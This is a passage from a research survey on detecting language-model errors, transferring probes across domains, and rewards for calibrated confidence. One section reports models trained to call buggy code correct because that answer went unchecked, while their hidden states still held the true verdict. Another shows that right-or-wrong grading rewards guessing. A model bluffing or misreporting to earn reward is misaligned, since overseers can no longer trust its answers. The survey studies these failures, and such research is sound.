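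The form of the answer might also explain some of the reversals. In Nemotron 4B, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi take such results as evidence that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. A simpler possibility is that both tasks require one of two verdicts, and the classifier detects which one the model gave. If a model answers "yes" too often about code, a classifier can predict its errors there by detecting a "yes". The same classifier would rank answers backwards in a domain where the model's "yes" is usually right and its "no" is often wrong.

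Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, also blame differences in answer format and type of error. Their detector adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input, like a prompt made of numbers instead of words. These vectors are trained together with a linear probe, while the model stays fixed. On datasets it was trained for, the detector works better than an ordinary probe. With Qwen3 32B, it raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.87 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.84 on medical questions. They then trained both detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two datasets and tested them on a third.

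| Dataset left out of training | Linear probe | Prompt Embedding Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (short answers) | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Medical exams (multiple choice) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems (worked solutions) | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The extra flexibility helped on trivia but hurt on word problems, and neither detector was much use on any of the three.

A detector may also learn to recognise a task instead of an error, a shortcut similar to the question-side ones that Seo and colleagues found. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. Llama 2 7B made unsupported statements in 86% of its descriptions of structured data, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags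 every data description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, almost as high as a leading detector's 0.73. A linear probe trained on the whole collection reached 0.80, but fell to 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

### Thresholds and error rates

Different error rates can make a threshold seem to transfer well or badly, regardless of how good the detector is. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested six detectors on four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. These detectors use what a model writes instead of its hidden states, for instance by checking whether five sampled answers agree. Cherif chose each detector's threshold in one domain, applied it in the others and averaged the results over the six detectors. The measure was

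F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. The last row below is not from HalluScan. It follows from the error rates alone and gives the score for flagging every answer.

| Threshold chosen on | Commonsense (2.5% wrong) | Search questions (74% wrong) | Common misconceptions (93% wrong) |
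|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Search questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None: flag every answer | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The thresholds do worse than flagging everything when transferred between search questions and misconceptions, even though they seem to transfer well. Cherif rightly attributes the pattern to the error rates. The matrix is weak evidence about whether the detectors themselves work in a new domain, because it covers only 50 questions per domain and includes only five wrong answers on commonsense.

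In the same tests, the best-calibrated detector had an average calibration error of 0.08 but ranked answers hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53. The agreement check ranked them better, with an AUROC of 0.64, but its calibration error was 0.37. A study can therefore report success or failure depending on whether it measures calibration or ranking. Three of the six detectors gave right answers more suspicious scores than wrong ones, and Cherif reversed those scores before comparing the methods.

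### Detectors that carried over

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, report much better transfer. They start from the idea that small disturbances should not change an answer the model knows, but may change one near its knowledge boundary. Their detector is a small neural network that uses hidden states from three layers. During training, they disturb the input by swapping words or adding random noise to the hidden states, and minimise

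loss = prediction error + λ × max(0, d*V*/dδ)

where *V* is the network's confidence that the model is right and δ is the size of the disturbance. The second term penalises the network whenever its confidence rises as the disturbance grows.

They trained the network on TriviaQA and tested it on CoQA, which consists of conversations about a passage, and on PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame. The table gives AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. Random guessing gets an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases, which can differ between datasets, but an AUROC of 50%. The figures therefore can't be compared between datasets or with AUROCs. The untrained methods use token probabilities or the model's stated confidence.

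| Model and test set | Best untrained method | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CoQA | 53 | 71 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B, CoQA | 54 | 68 | 81 |
| Qwen3 4B, CoQA | 63 | 73 | 89 |
| Falcon 7B, CoQA | 37 | 48 | 66 |
| Llama 2 7B, PopQA | 20 | 54 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B, PopQA | 27 | 53 | 67 |
| Qwen3 4B, PopQA | 14 | 49 | 64 |
| Falcon 7B, PopQA | 17 | 40 | 61 |

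The transferred detector beat the untrained methods by 11 to 35 points in every case, but scored 5 to 21 points below a detector trained on the test domain. Luan and colleagues credit the stability training with capturing a general property of knowledge boundaries. However, they did not test an ordinary probe in the same way. The transfer may therefore come from the similarity of the datasets, since PopQA, like TriviaQA, consists of questions with short factual answers.

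Similarity is a less obvious explanation for the transfer from code to prose in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025). Gros and Devanbu collected programs written by GPT-4o, used tests to find the faulty ones, and had stronger models repair them with as few changes as possible. They trained a probe on the hidden states of a small code model with half a billion parameters to predict which parts of a program would need changing. Without further training, the probe separated sound answers from hallucinated ones in 1,200 samples of ordinary text with an AUROC of 0.72.

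The ranking transferred better than the probabilities, which were overconfident. Gros and Devanbu measured these with a skill score:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the probabilities) / (mean squared error of always giving the average rate)

A score of 0 means that the probabilities are no better than predicting the average rate every time, and 1 is perfect. After rescaling on marked prose answers, the probe scored 0.07, so its predictions were still weak. The small code model processed text that other models had written, so this result is not evidence of self-knowledge. The probe may be detecting signs of error visible in the text itself.

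### Distance between domains

Most of the negative results come from pairs of datasets that differ in subject, answer format and error rate at once, while most of the positive ones come from sets of short factual questions. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found both patterns in one model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes for three sets of factual questions worked on each other's questions, but probes for biology questions and word problems did not transfer to or from the rest. Pairs of probes with more similar directions transferred better (correlation 0.59). Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and Azizian and colleagues conclude that each task has its own direction.

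Cosine similarity can exaggerate how different two probes are, because it counts dimensions in which the hidden states hardly vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, weight each dimension by its variation in the test data, using the covariance matrix *C*:

similarity = *w*₁ᵀ *C* *w*₂ / √( *w*₁ᵀ *C* *w*₁ × *w*₂ᵀ *C* *w*₂ )

Two probes with directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) look almost opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.8. But if their first input has a variance of 1 and their second only 0.01, weighting by variance gives a similarity of 0.91/1.09, or 0.83, and the probes rank most answers alike. In tests on Llama 3.3 70B, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. But calculating it requires a probe trained on marked answers from the new domain, so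 it can explain a failure afterwards but can't predict one in a domain without marked answers.

Ying and colleagues studied probes for detecting whether a statement is true or honest, which differs slightly from whether a model will answer correctly. The probes transferred well between facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics, but were close to chance when the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. Evidently, a domain can be new in ways other than the subject of the question.

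A detector also doesn't always work better in domains that seem closer to its training data. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained detectors on RAGTruth, which includes summaries, and tested them on another collection. Their AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.94 on answers to questions but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, worse than on dialogues, which RAGTruth doesn't contain. Detectors failed to transfer between trivia and biomedical questions in Azizian and colleagues' tests but did transfer in Cavus and colleagues', although both used the BioASQ collection. Cavus and colleagues used neurons from every layer instead of one hidden state, and trained only on questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, which removes the borderline cases.

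The choice of layer also affects how well a detector transfers. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the best layer for judging finished answers was typically about two thirds of the way through the model for trivia and word problems, but nine tenths for medical exams. Gros and Devanbu's probe transferred less well to prose when it used later layers. Picking the best layer for a new domain requires marked answers from that domain, which makes transfer look better than it would be in practice. *DRIFT* (2026) avoids this by fixing the layer in advance. Its detector, which uses only the question, still had AUROCs of mostly 0.72 to 0.88 on datasets it had not been trained on.

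### Training on many domains

A detector trained on many domains usually works on all of them. Ying and colleagues' joint probe did about as well on each kind of statement as a probe trained only on that kind, including in cases where a single-domain probe had failed. They infer that a general direction exists but that training on one domain fails to find it. *DRIFT* also reports strong results on all four datasets after joint training, and concludes that the detector had learned features that don't depend on the dataset.

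In both cases, however, the training data included the test domains. A detector can pass such a test by combining directions that each work in only one domain. Suppose right and wrong answers differ along (1, 0, 0) in trivia, (0, 1, 0) in law and (0, 0, 1) in medicine. A probe trained on trivia and law can use (1, 1, 0), which works in both, but it gives right and wrong medical answers the same average score. Azizian and colleagues found evidence of this arrangement. The sum of seven probes, each trained on one dataset, worked about as well as a single probe trained on all seven datasets. A probe trained on six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, and no weighted combination of the six separate probes matched that probe either.

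Broader training can still help in a domain it leaves out, as Kadavath and colleagues found when they tested P(IK) on word problems. The extra training tasks presumably had something in common with word problems. But Gros and Devanbu found that a probe can transfer poorly even among programming tasks. They used four collections of these tasks, three of which consist of short, artificial exercises. When trained on marked examples from all four, a probe on the small code model had a skill score of 0.19 for predicting which lines of GPT-4o's code would need repair. When they left one collection out of the training, the probe's score on that collection was between 0 and 0.08, even after rescaling.

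## Domains with plentiful and scarce training feedback

All these tests of transfer used questions with known answers, because a detector can't be scored without them. It is harder to tell what happens when a user moves from a domain with plentiful feedback to one with scarce feedback. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, and it can check a formal proof line by line. In philosophy, experts disagree about whether an argument succeeds. A company that follows one strategy never finds out how the others would have turned out. A forecast for 2050 can't be checked until long after today's models are out of use.

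Feedback can be plentiful for some questions in a subject and scarce for others. Philosophy includes dates and attributions that anyone can look up, and a forecast about next month can soon be checked. But programming includes claims that are hard to confirm, because tests can expose a program's errors without proving it correct.

### Extending rewards beyond mathematics and code

Training with verifiable rewards has stayed largely within mathematics and code because it needs an automatic check. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, try to remove this restriction. Their method takes a reference answer and measures how probable the model finds it after reasoning about the question. The reward is

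reward = average token probability of the reference answer after reasoning − the same average without reasoning

with negative values set to zero. If reasoning raises the average from 0.40 to 0.75, the reward is 0.35. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics, and its average score on four general benchmarks rose from 44.9% to 56.1%. Training with rule-based checks reached 54.7%. The method helps where a correct answer can take many forms, but someone still has to supply a reference answer.

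Another option is a reward model, a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that gains on open-ended tasks depend on such a model, and that a correctness checker soon stops helping on them. But reward models reflect the preferences in their training data. A field can therefore have millions of graded replies but little reliable feedback on which replies are right.

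### Confidence when only correctness counts

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward only for correct answers. During training, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the standard deviation fell from about 0.08 to 0.03.

They tested the model on five sets of competition problems and measured confidence in two ways, from token probabilities and from the number the model stated. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into groups by confidence. The overconfidence column covers only groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. (It apparently averages over those groups alone, since it can exceed the overall error.)

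| Confidence measure | Accuracy | Calibration error | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated number, before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated number, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Calibration error fell by both measures, mainly because the model got more answers right. For example, if a model's confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.98 while its accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.28, but the model now gives its remaining errors a confidence of 0.98. In Ma and colleagues' results, overconfidence rose by one measure and fell by the other. Both measures became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and the model's stated confidence ended up ranking them at close to chance level.

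The reward explains part of this. The average reward for a question equals the total probability that the model gives to correct solutions, so the model earns the maximum whether it puts all the probability on one correct solution or spreads it over several. The reward therefore allows a collapse onto one solution but doesn't require it, although Ma and colleagues present that collapse as the only optimum. Stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, since a wrong answer earns zero whether the model states 0.2 or 0.99.

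### Why right-or-wrong grading pays for guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading encourages models to guess. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* on average, and abstaining never earns more. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for "I don't know". They conclude that new tests for hallucination will achieve little while the main benchmarks continue to reward guessing.

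Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the question, and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining still earns 0, so answering is worthwhile when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Expanding both sides and cancelling the *pt* terms leaves *p* > *t*.

A confidence threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 0.75 gives 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 0.9 gives 9. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.2 points by answering at a threshold of 0.75. At 0.9 it loses an average of 1 point, so it should abstain. Stating the threshold lets the same model guess when the stakes are low, as in a pub quiz, and abstain when they are high, as with drug doses.

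Credit for abstaining has a similar effect. The K2 Team gave a quarter point for an abstention, so answering is worthwhile when the model's confidence is above 25%. Both schemes reward a model for acting on an estimate of *p*, but both need someone to mark the answers.

### Paying for claims that nobody checks

A reward can also teach a model to make claims it has reason to doubt. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether Python functions were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, earning a reward of *r* if a program confirmed the failure. It could also answer "correct" and earn *b* without any check, so a model that bluffed by calling a buggy function correct always earned *b*.

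If the model finds a valid failing input with probability *p* and the reward for finding one is *r*, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. It should earn more than bluffing, which has reward *b*, when *pr*/*b* is above 1. One of Bottman and Oblomkov's code models started with a *p* of 0.735, so with *r* at 1, the reward for an unchecked "correct" had to stay below 0.735. They tested this rule in seven settings, including one where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest answer in at most 20% of the relevant cases.

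Rewarding bug reports too heavily causes the opposite error. At a reward ratio of 3, two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

They also compared rewards from a real check with rewards given at random, at the rate the starting model would have earned them. The task was to decide whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the real check recovered from an early decline and gave the honest answer in 68 to 85% of the relevant cases, while all four runs with random rewards collapsed. The average reward was the same at the start, but only the real check gave more reward as the model's attempts improved.

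When honesty collapsed in this task, a linear probe fitted before training could still recover the true verdict from the hidden states. Reward training had changed the model's answers without erasing the information that contradicted them. Something similar might happen in philosophy or strategy if graders reward confident verdicts they can't check, although nobody has tested this.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

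If a correctness reward ignores confidence, developers can add a term that doesn't. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and then state its confidence *c*. With *z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

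*p*[1 − (1 − *c*)²] − (1 − *p*)*c*² = 2*pc* − *c*²

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 0.3, it scores 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09 on average. If it states 1, it scores 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The model always does best by stating a confidence *c* equal to its probability *p* of being right, which scores *p*² on average. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

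The logarithmic score, which forecasters often use, lacks this second property. It adds log *c* for a right answer and log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. The honest model in the example would earn about −0.31 on average, counting the point for a right answer, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn exactly 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a perverse incentive to give wrong answers. The Brier score removes this incentive because the honest choice never earns less than 0 on average.

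Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer. Calibration error was 0.37 with the correctness reward and 0.03 with RLCR, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). When the training questions were mathematical, RLCR reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

Later papers proposed several changes to RLCR. On one set of competition problems, Ma and colleagues measured 32.8% accuracy with RLCR and 40.0% with the correctness reward alone. They argue that a single reward makes accuracy and calibration compete. Their method, DCPO, rewards the solution tokens only for correctness and the stated-confidence tokens only for calibration. The target for the stated confidence combines whether the attempt was correct with the model's success rate over several attempts at the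 same question. DCPO reached 41.6% accuracy on the same problems and had a lower calibration error than RLCR (0.188 against 0.224).

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before reward training, three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reward training can reinforce only the outputs a model produces, so it rarely reinforces low confidence. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

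Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model to imitate answers that state a suitable confidence. The target confidence is the average of the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the model's success rate on the question over 50 attempts. If the model succeeds 40% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. The training examples include each target value equally often, so the model also practises stating low confidence.

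Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoid stated numbers altogether. They reserve two tokens, H and L, and compute

*c* = P(H) / ( P(H) + P(L) )

This value can vary smoothly, and training can adjust it directly without waiting for the model to output a better number. The method, CREDO, produced 372 usable confidence thresholds on mathematics, compared with 15 for RLCR.

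In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask the model to predict whether its attempt will succeed, then give extra weight in training to attempts it predicted wrongly. On science questions, after ordinary training the model failed in 34% of the attempts it expected to succeed. This fell to 21% when wrongly predicted attempts counted one and a half times, but only to 33% when the extra weight went to random attempts. On a tool-use task, the rate was 36% with either weighting.

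### Confidence outside the trained domain

Wang and colleagues also ran the most useful test outside mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, then tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions. Most of the non-mathematics sets ask for facts, and a few require reasoning or reading a passage.

| Training on mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, other questions | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other questions |
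|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.657 |
| Correctness reward | 0.315 | 0.515 | 0.732 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.799 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.824 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.863 | 0.713 |

The correctness reward slightly improved calibration on mathematics and worsened it elsewhere, as one would expect if confidence rises everywhere but accuracy rises only in the trained field. Accuracy rose from 59% to 64% on mathematics and fell from 45% to 44% on the other questions.

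Damani and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. Before the model was trained on mathematics, its calibration error on other questions was 0.45. After training, the error was 0.49 with the correctness reward and 0.25 with RLCR.

Calibration error can fall just because the model has become less confident about everything. In the table, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the calibration error on other questions, but the AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. RLCR improved the ranking on other questions, though less than on mathematics. In Damani and colleagues' test, RLCR's AUROC on other questions was only 0.60, compared with 0.53 for the untrained model.

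Separate detectors transferred even less well. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of the model to judge answers from the one trained for correctness. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 on mathematics to 0.55 on other questions, and the AUROC of a linear probe on the final layer fell from 0.65 to 0.53.

Fan and colleagues tested transfer between programming and mathematics. Models trained on code had a calibration error on mathematics of 0.335 with the correctness reward, 0.170 with RLCR and 0.117 with CREDO. The lower errors with RLCR and CREDO are encouraging, but both fields have plentiful training feedback, and Qwen3-8B's developers had probably already trained it heavily in both.

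The factual questions in Wang and colleagues' test are closer to the case of interest, because the model received no feedback on them in this round of training. But they too have definite answers, and its pre-training data included a great deal of text about their subjects. The results show that confidence learned from feedback on mathematical answers partly carries over to factual questions, but it may not carry over to questions where nobody knows whether an answer is right.

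### Training and checking without labels

All of these rewards use *z*, the verdict on whether the answer is right, and so does every probe that predicts success. A developer who lacks these verdicts in a sparse-feedback field can't train the signal there. The developer also can't test whether a signal trained elsewhere works in that field, because calibration error and AUROC require answers marked right or wrong.

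One way to try to escape the circle is to have the model generate its own training labels. The model answers each question several times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that performance improves at first but then quickly collapses. The model reinforces its own mistakes, which makes the next round of labels less accurate. Training was stable when the researchers excluded the wrong labels, but they needed the true answers to identify which labels were wrong.

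Human judges can supply verdicts, but the model then learns to predict those verdicts rather than whether its answers are correct. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a panel misjudges one answer in five, whether the answer is right or wrong. The panel will approve 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the answers, so a model trained on its verdicts should learn to state an average confidence of about 74%. If the judges share a bias, the model will also learn to be confident in answers that fit that bias.

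In forecasting, developers can partly make up for scarce feedback by training on past questions whose outcomes they know, as long as the model hasn't already read about those outcomes. But a new thirty-year forecast still takes thirty years to check, and short-range questions may be a poor guide to long-range ones.

Some errors in confidence can be detected without knowing which answer is correct. If a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to "yes" and, in another attempt, 0.7 to "no", at least one of those confidences is too high, because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Damani and colleagues applied this check to sets of competing answers. Outside the training domain, the totals exceeded 1 for both the correctness reward and RLCR, though RLCR's were much closer to 1. The check would also work on a disputed question in strategy, provided the answers exclude one another. But passing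 it doesn't show that a model's confidence is accurate, since a model that always gives 0.5 to each of two answers would pass without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Looking for an internal trace of feedback

A model might contain a trace of how much reliable feedback it received on a kind of question. Researchers could train a detector to recognise this trace in fields with known answers, then use it to look for the trace in fields without them. No published study appears to have varied the amount of feedback and looked for this trace in the hidden states. Anthropic's comparison of two models with different pre-training data did not vary how often the models received feedback.

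In the closest study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, from successive stages of training with verifiable rewards. The model's first-attempt accuracy on school word problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They also inserted arithmetic mistakes into worked solutions and trained probes to detect them from the model's hidden states. The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, with no clear trend.

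A different probe could tell early versions of the model from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer, but was near chance during the reasoning. Reward training had therefore caused a detectable change, though it might be only a change in how the model writes its answers. The experiment also compared stages of training in one field, rather than fields with different amounts of feedback.

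A direct experiment would use rewards to train two copies of one model on the same exam questions in two fields, such as mathematics and law, where the questions have agreed answers. Both copies would make the same number of attempts. Copy A would be rewarded for correct answers in mathematics and at random in law, as often as the starting model would have earned rewards there. Copy B would receive the reverse. The main difference between the copies would then be which field's rewards depend on correctness. The random rewards, borrowed from Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery, may have effects of their own, so a third copy should receive no reward training.

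The researchers would then match the questions for difficulty. They could have each copy answer every question 20 times and keep only the questions that each copy gets right 8 to 12 times. Without this step, a probe might detect only that mathematics had become easier for copy A. Researchers can easily mistake difficulty for an internal signal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than simple features of the prompt.

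Even with matched questions, a probe can tell mathematics from law, so it may seem to detect feedback when it only detects the subject. Giving real verdicts to mathematics in copy A and to law in copy B distinguishes the two cases. Suppose a probe trained on copy A scores mathematics above law in 90% of pairs. If it detects the subject, it will do the same in copy B, where its AUROC for detecting real feedback will be 0.1. If it detects feedback, it will score law above mathematics in copy B, and the AUROC will be 0.9. Using many fields, and testing the probe on fields it was not trained on, would make the result more convincing.

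The same copies could show whether sparse feedback weakens the model's internal signal of whether its answer is right. For each copy, the researchers would train a probe to predict whether its answers to legal questions are right, using answer keys that copy B learned from and copy A did not. If the probe worked better on copy B for questions of equal difficulty, reliable feedback would seem to have improved the signal. Steering the model along the probe's direction could then test whether it uses this signal when stating its confidence.

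An internal trace of feedback would also have to outperform a much simpler method. Developers know which fields they rewarded, so they can train a classifier to flag questions from other fields without access to hidden states. A model can also be competent in a field where it received no feedback. *Where and What to Reward?* found that training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics with verified answers. Even a detector that perfectly recognised fields without verified feedback would have wrongly flagged that model's mathematics.

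## From an internal signal to "I don't know"

A probe helps the person who runs it, but users see only what the model writes. The information in the hidden states can alert them to the model's limits only if it affects the answer, and training a model to predict text does not seem to be enough to make that happen.

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch using only 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. The model had no later training on graded answers, so nobody had rewarded it for admitting ignorance.

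They measured the perplexity of 92 statements about real events and 92 about invented ones, such as an order to the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire. Perplexity averaged 31 for the real events and 75 for the invented ones. It averaged 133 when a statement added a fictional act to a real event. In one of these, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination in 1057, which he did, and then presents the art of flying.

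Each real statement occurs at most once in the training text, so the model had not memorised them whole. But some of their phrases are common there, such as one about the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi, which occurs 40 times. The phrase for attacking the Arabs never occurs. The gap in perplexity may therefore reflect rare combinations of words as much as knowledge of history. The invented events also had lower perplexity than a general set of Classical Chinese prompts (75 against 229), so a fixed threshold would have classified most of them as familiar.

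Classical Chinese has many phrases for admitting ignorance, such as "not known" and "never heard of". Chen and colleagues counted them in the model's replies at seven points during training. The average rate was 8.3% for familiar questions and 3.5% for unfamiliar ones, whereas an honest speaker would admit ignorance more often on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers call this difference only suggestive, because the seven versions come from one training run and aren't independent. Their explanation is that officials in old texts often profess ignorance out of politeness before giving a detailed answer, and the model copies this habit when a question looks familiar.

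Tests on seven small English and Japanese models gave similar results. Of the eight models tested in total, all but the two smallest Japanese models had higher perplexity on invented history, and none used phrases of ignorance to signal missing knowledge. The largest has only 1.56 billion parameters, so a much larger model might differ. The result fits what Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma, where chat training seems to have linked declining to answer with known-name features that pre-training had already produced.

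### Problems with no answer

Researchers often study the gap between a model's internal signal and its answer with unsolvable problems, because they can design them and know for certain what the right response is. One such problem is to count the licence plates that have two different letters followed by two different digits, if the two letters must also be the same. No plate can meet both conditions on the letters, but Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170.

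Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, trained two probes on cases like this. The first predicts whether a problem is solvable, and the second predicts whether the model will treat it as solvable. For the licence plate problem, the first correctly predicted that it was unsolvable, and the second correctly predicted that the model would treat it as solvable. The test set had 313 ordinary mathematics problems and 1,102 altered versions with a missing fact or a contradiction.

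Across seven models, the solvability probe had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.87, and the probe for the model's verdict had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.94. The cosine similarity between the probes' directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, so the directions are related but distinct. When a model made up an answer instead of abstaining, the verdict probe's score changed much more than the solvability probe's. Xiros and colleagues infer that fabrication arises mainly in the model's output, while its internal signal of solvability remains.

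Part of this result follows from how they built the probes. The second probe learned to tell abstentions from attempts, so its score should differ between the two. They also tried telling the models that a problem was very probably unsolvable. This changed only the second probe's prediction in 27 to 55% of cases, and only the first's in 8 to 13%. But they had trained both probes on all the prompts together. Because a problem's solvability is the same under every prompt, this training encourages the first probe to ignore the wording.

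Steering Qwen3-4B's hidden states towards "unsolvable" made the model abandon problems it could solve, with false abstentions rising from 1% to between 60 and 80% at high strength. When Xiros and colleagues steered only at tokens where the solvability probe indicated that something was wrong, this side effect mostly disappeared, and the model still abstained more often on unsolvable problems. In Llama and Gemma, the same steering changed the probes' scores but had no measurable effect on abstention. A probe can detect solvability in those models, but there is no evidence that the models use the directions it finds.

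In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) used prompts that break a formal rule, such as asking for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, or for the result of a Python command that can only raise an error. They removed the 100 dimensions in which the hidden states for answerable prompts vary most, then subtracted the average state for answerable prompts from the average for impossible ones. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of prompt with a mean AUROC of 0.94 in 11 models, before the models wrote anything. Difficulty doesn't explain this, since the same method separated hard from easy problems with an AUROC of only 0.61.

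Chat training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and earlier research had traced these refusals to a single direction in the hidden states. The average cosine similarity between that direction and the one for impossible problems was 0.09, whereas the two should nearly coincide if models turned down impossible problems in the same way. The similarity was already low in versions of the models that had only been pre-trained. Du and Hu conclude that the models contain a signal that a problem is impossible, but that it isn't connected to the refusal they learned.

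The steering results complicate this. Adding the impossibility direction to Mistral 7B made it treat valid problems as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer impossible problems that it had previously flagged. These effects were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those of random directions. So the signal can affect what the model says without going through safety refusal, and a model can say that the cotangent is undefined without refusing to answer. Other models were harder to steer. At one of the stronger settings, steering garbled about 10% of Mistral's outputs and 32 to 46% of the other three models', and it failed on mathematics in both directions for Qwen3-14B.

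Models also don't always abstain when a supplied passage doesn't answer the question. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2026) compares how often Llama 3 8B abstained on such questions with how often a direction in its hidden states flagged them as unanswerable.

| Question set | Model abstains, ordinary prompt | Model abstains when the prompt invites it | Direction flags the question |
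|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 57% | 80% |
| RepLiQA | 15% | 42% | 96% |
| Natural Questions | 48% | 64% | 80% |
| MuSiQue | 69% | 89% | 78% |

A sentence inviting the model to abstain raised the abstention rate by 16 to 27 points, so some failures come from how people ask. A large gap remained on three of the four sets. Adding the direction strongly enough made the models abstain in 96% of cases, but Lavi and colleagues had picked it from many candidates because it made the word "unanswerable" more likely.

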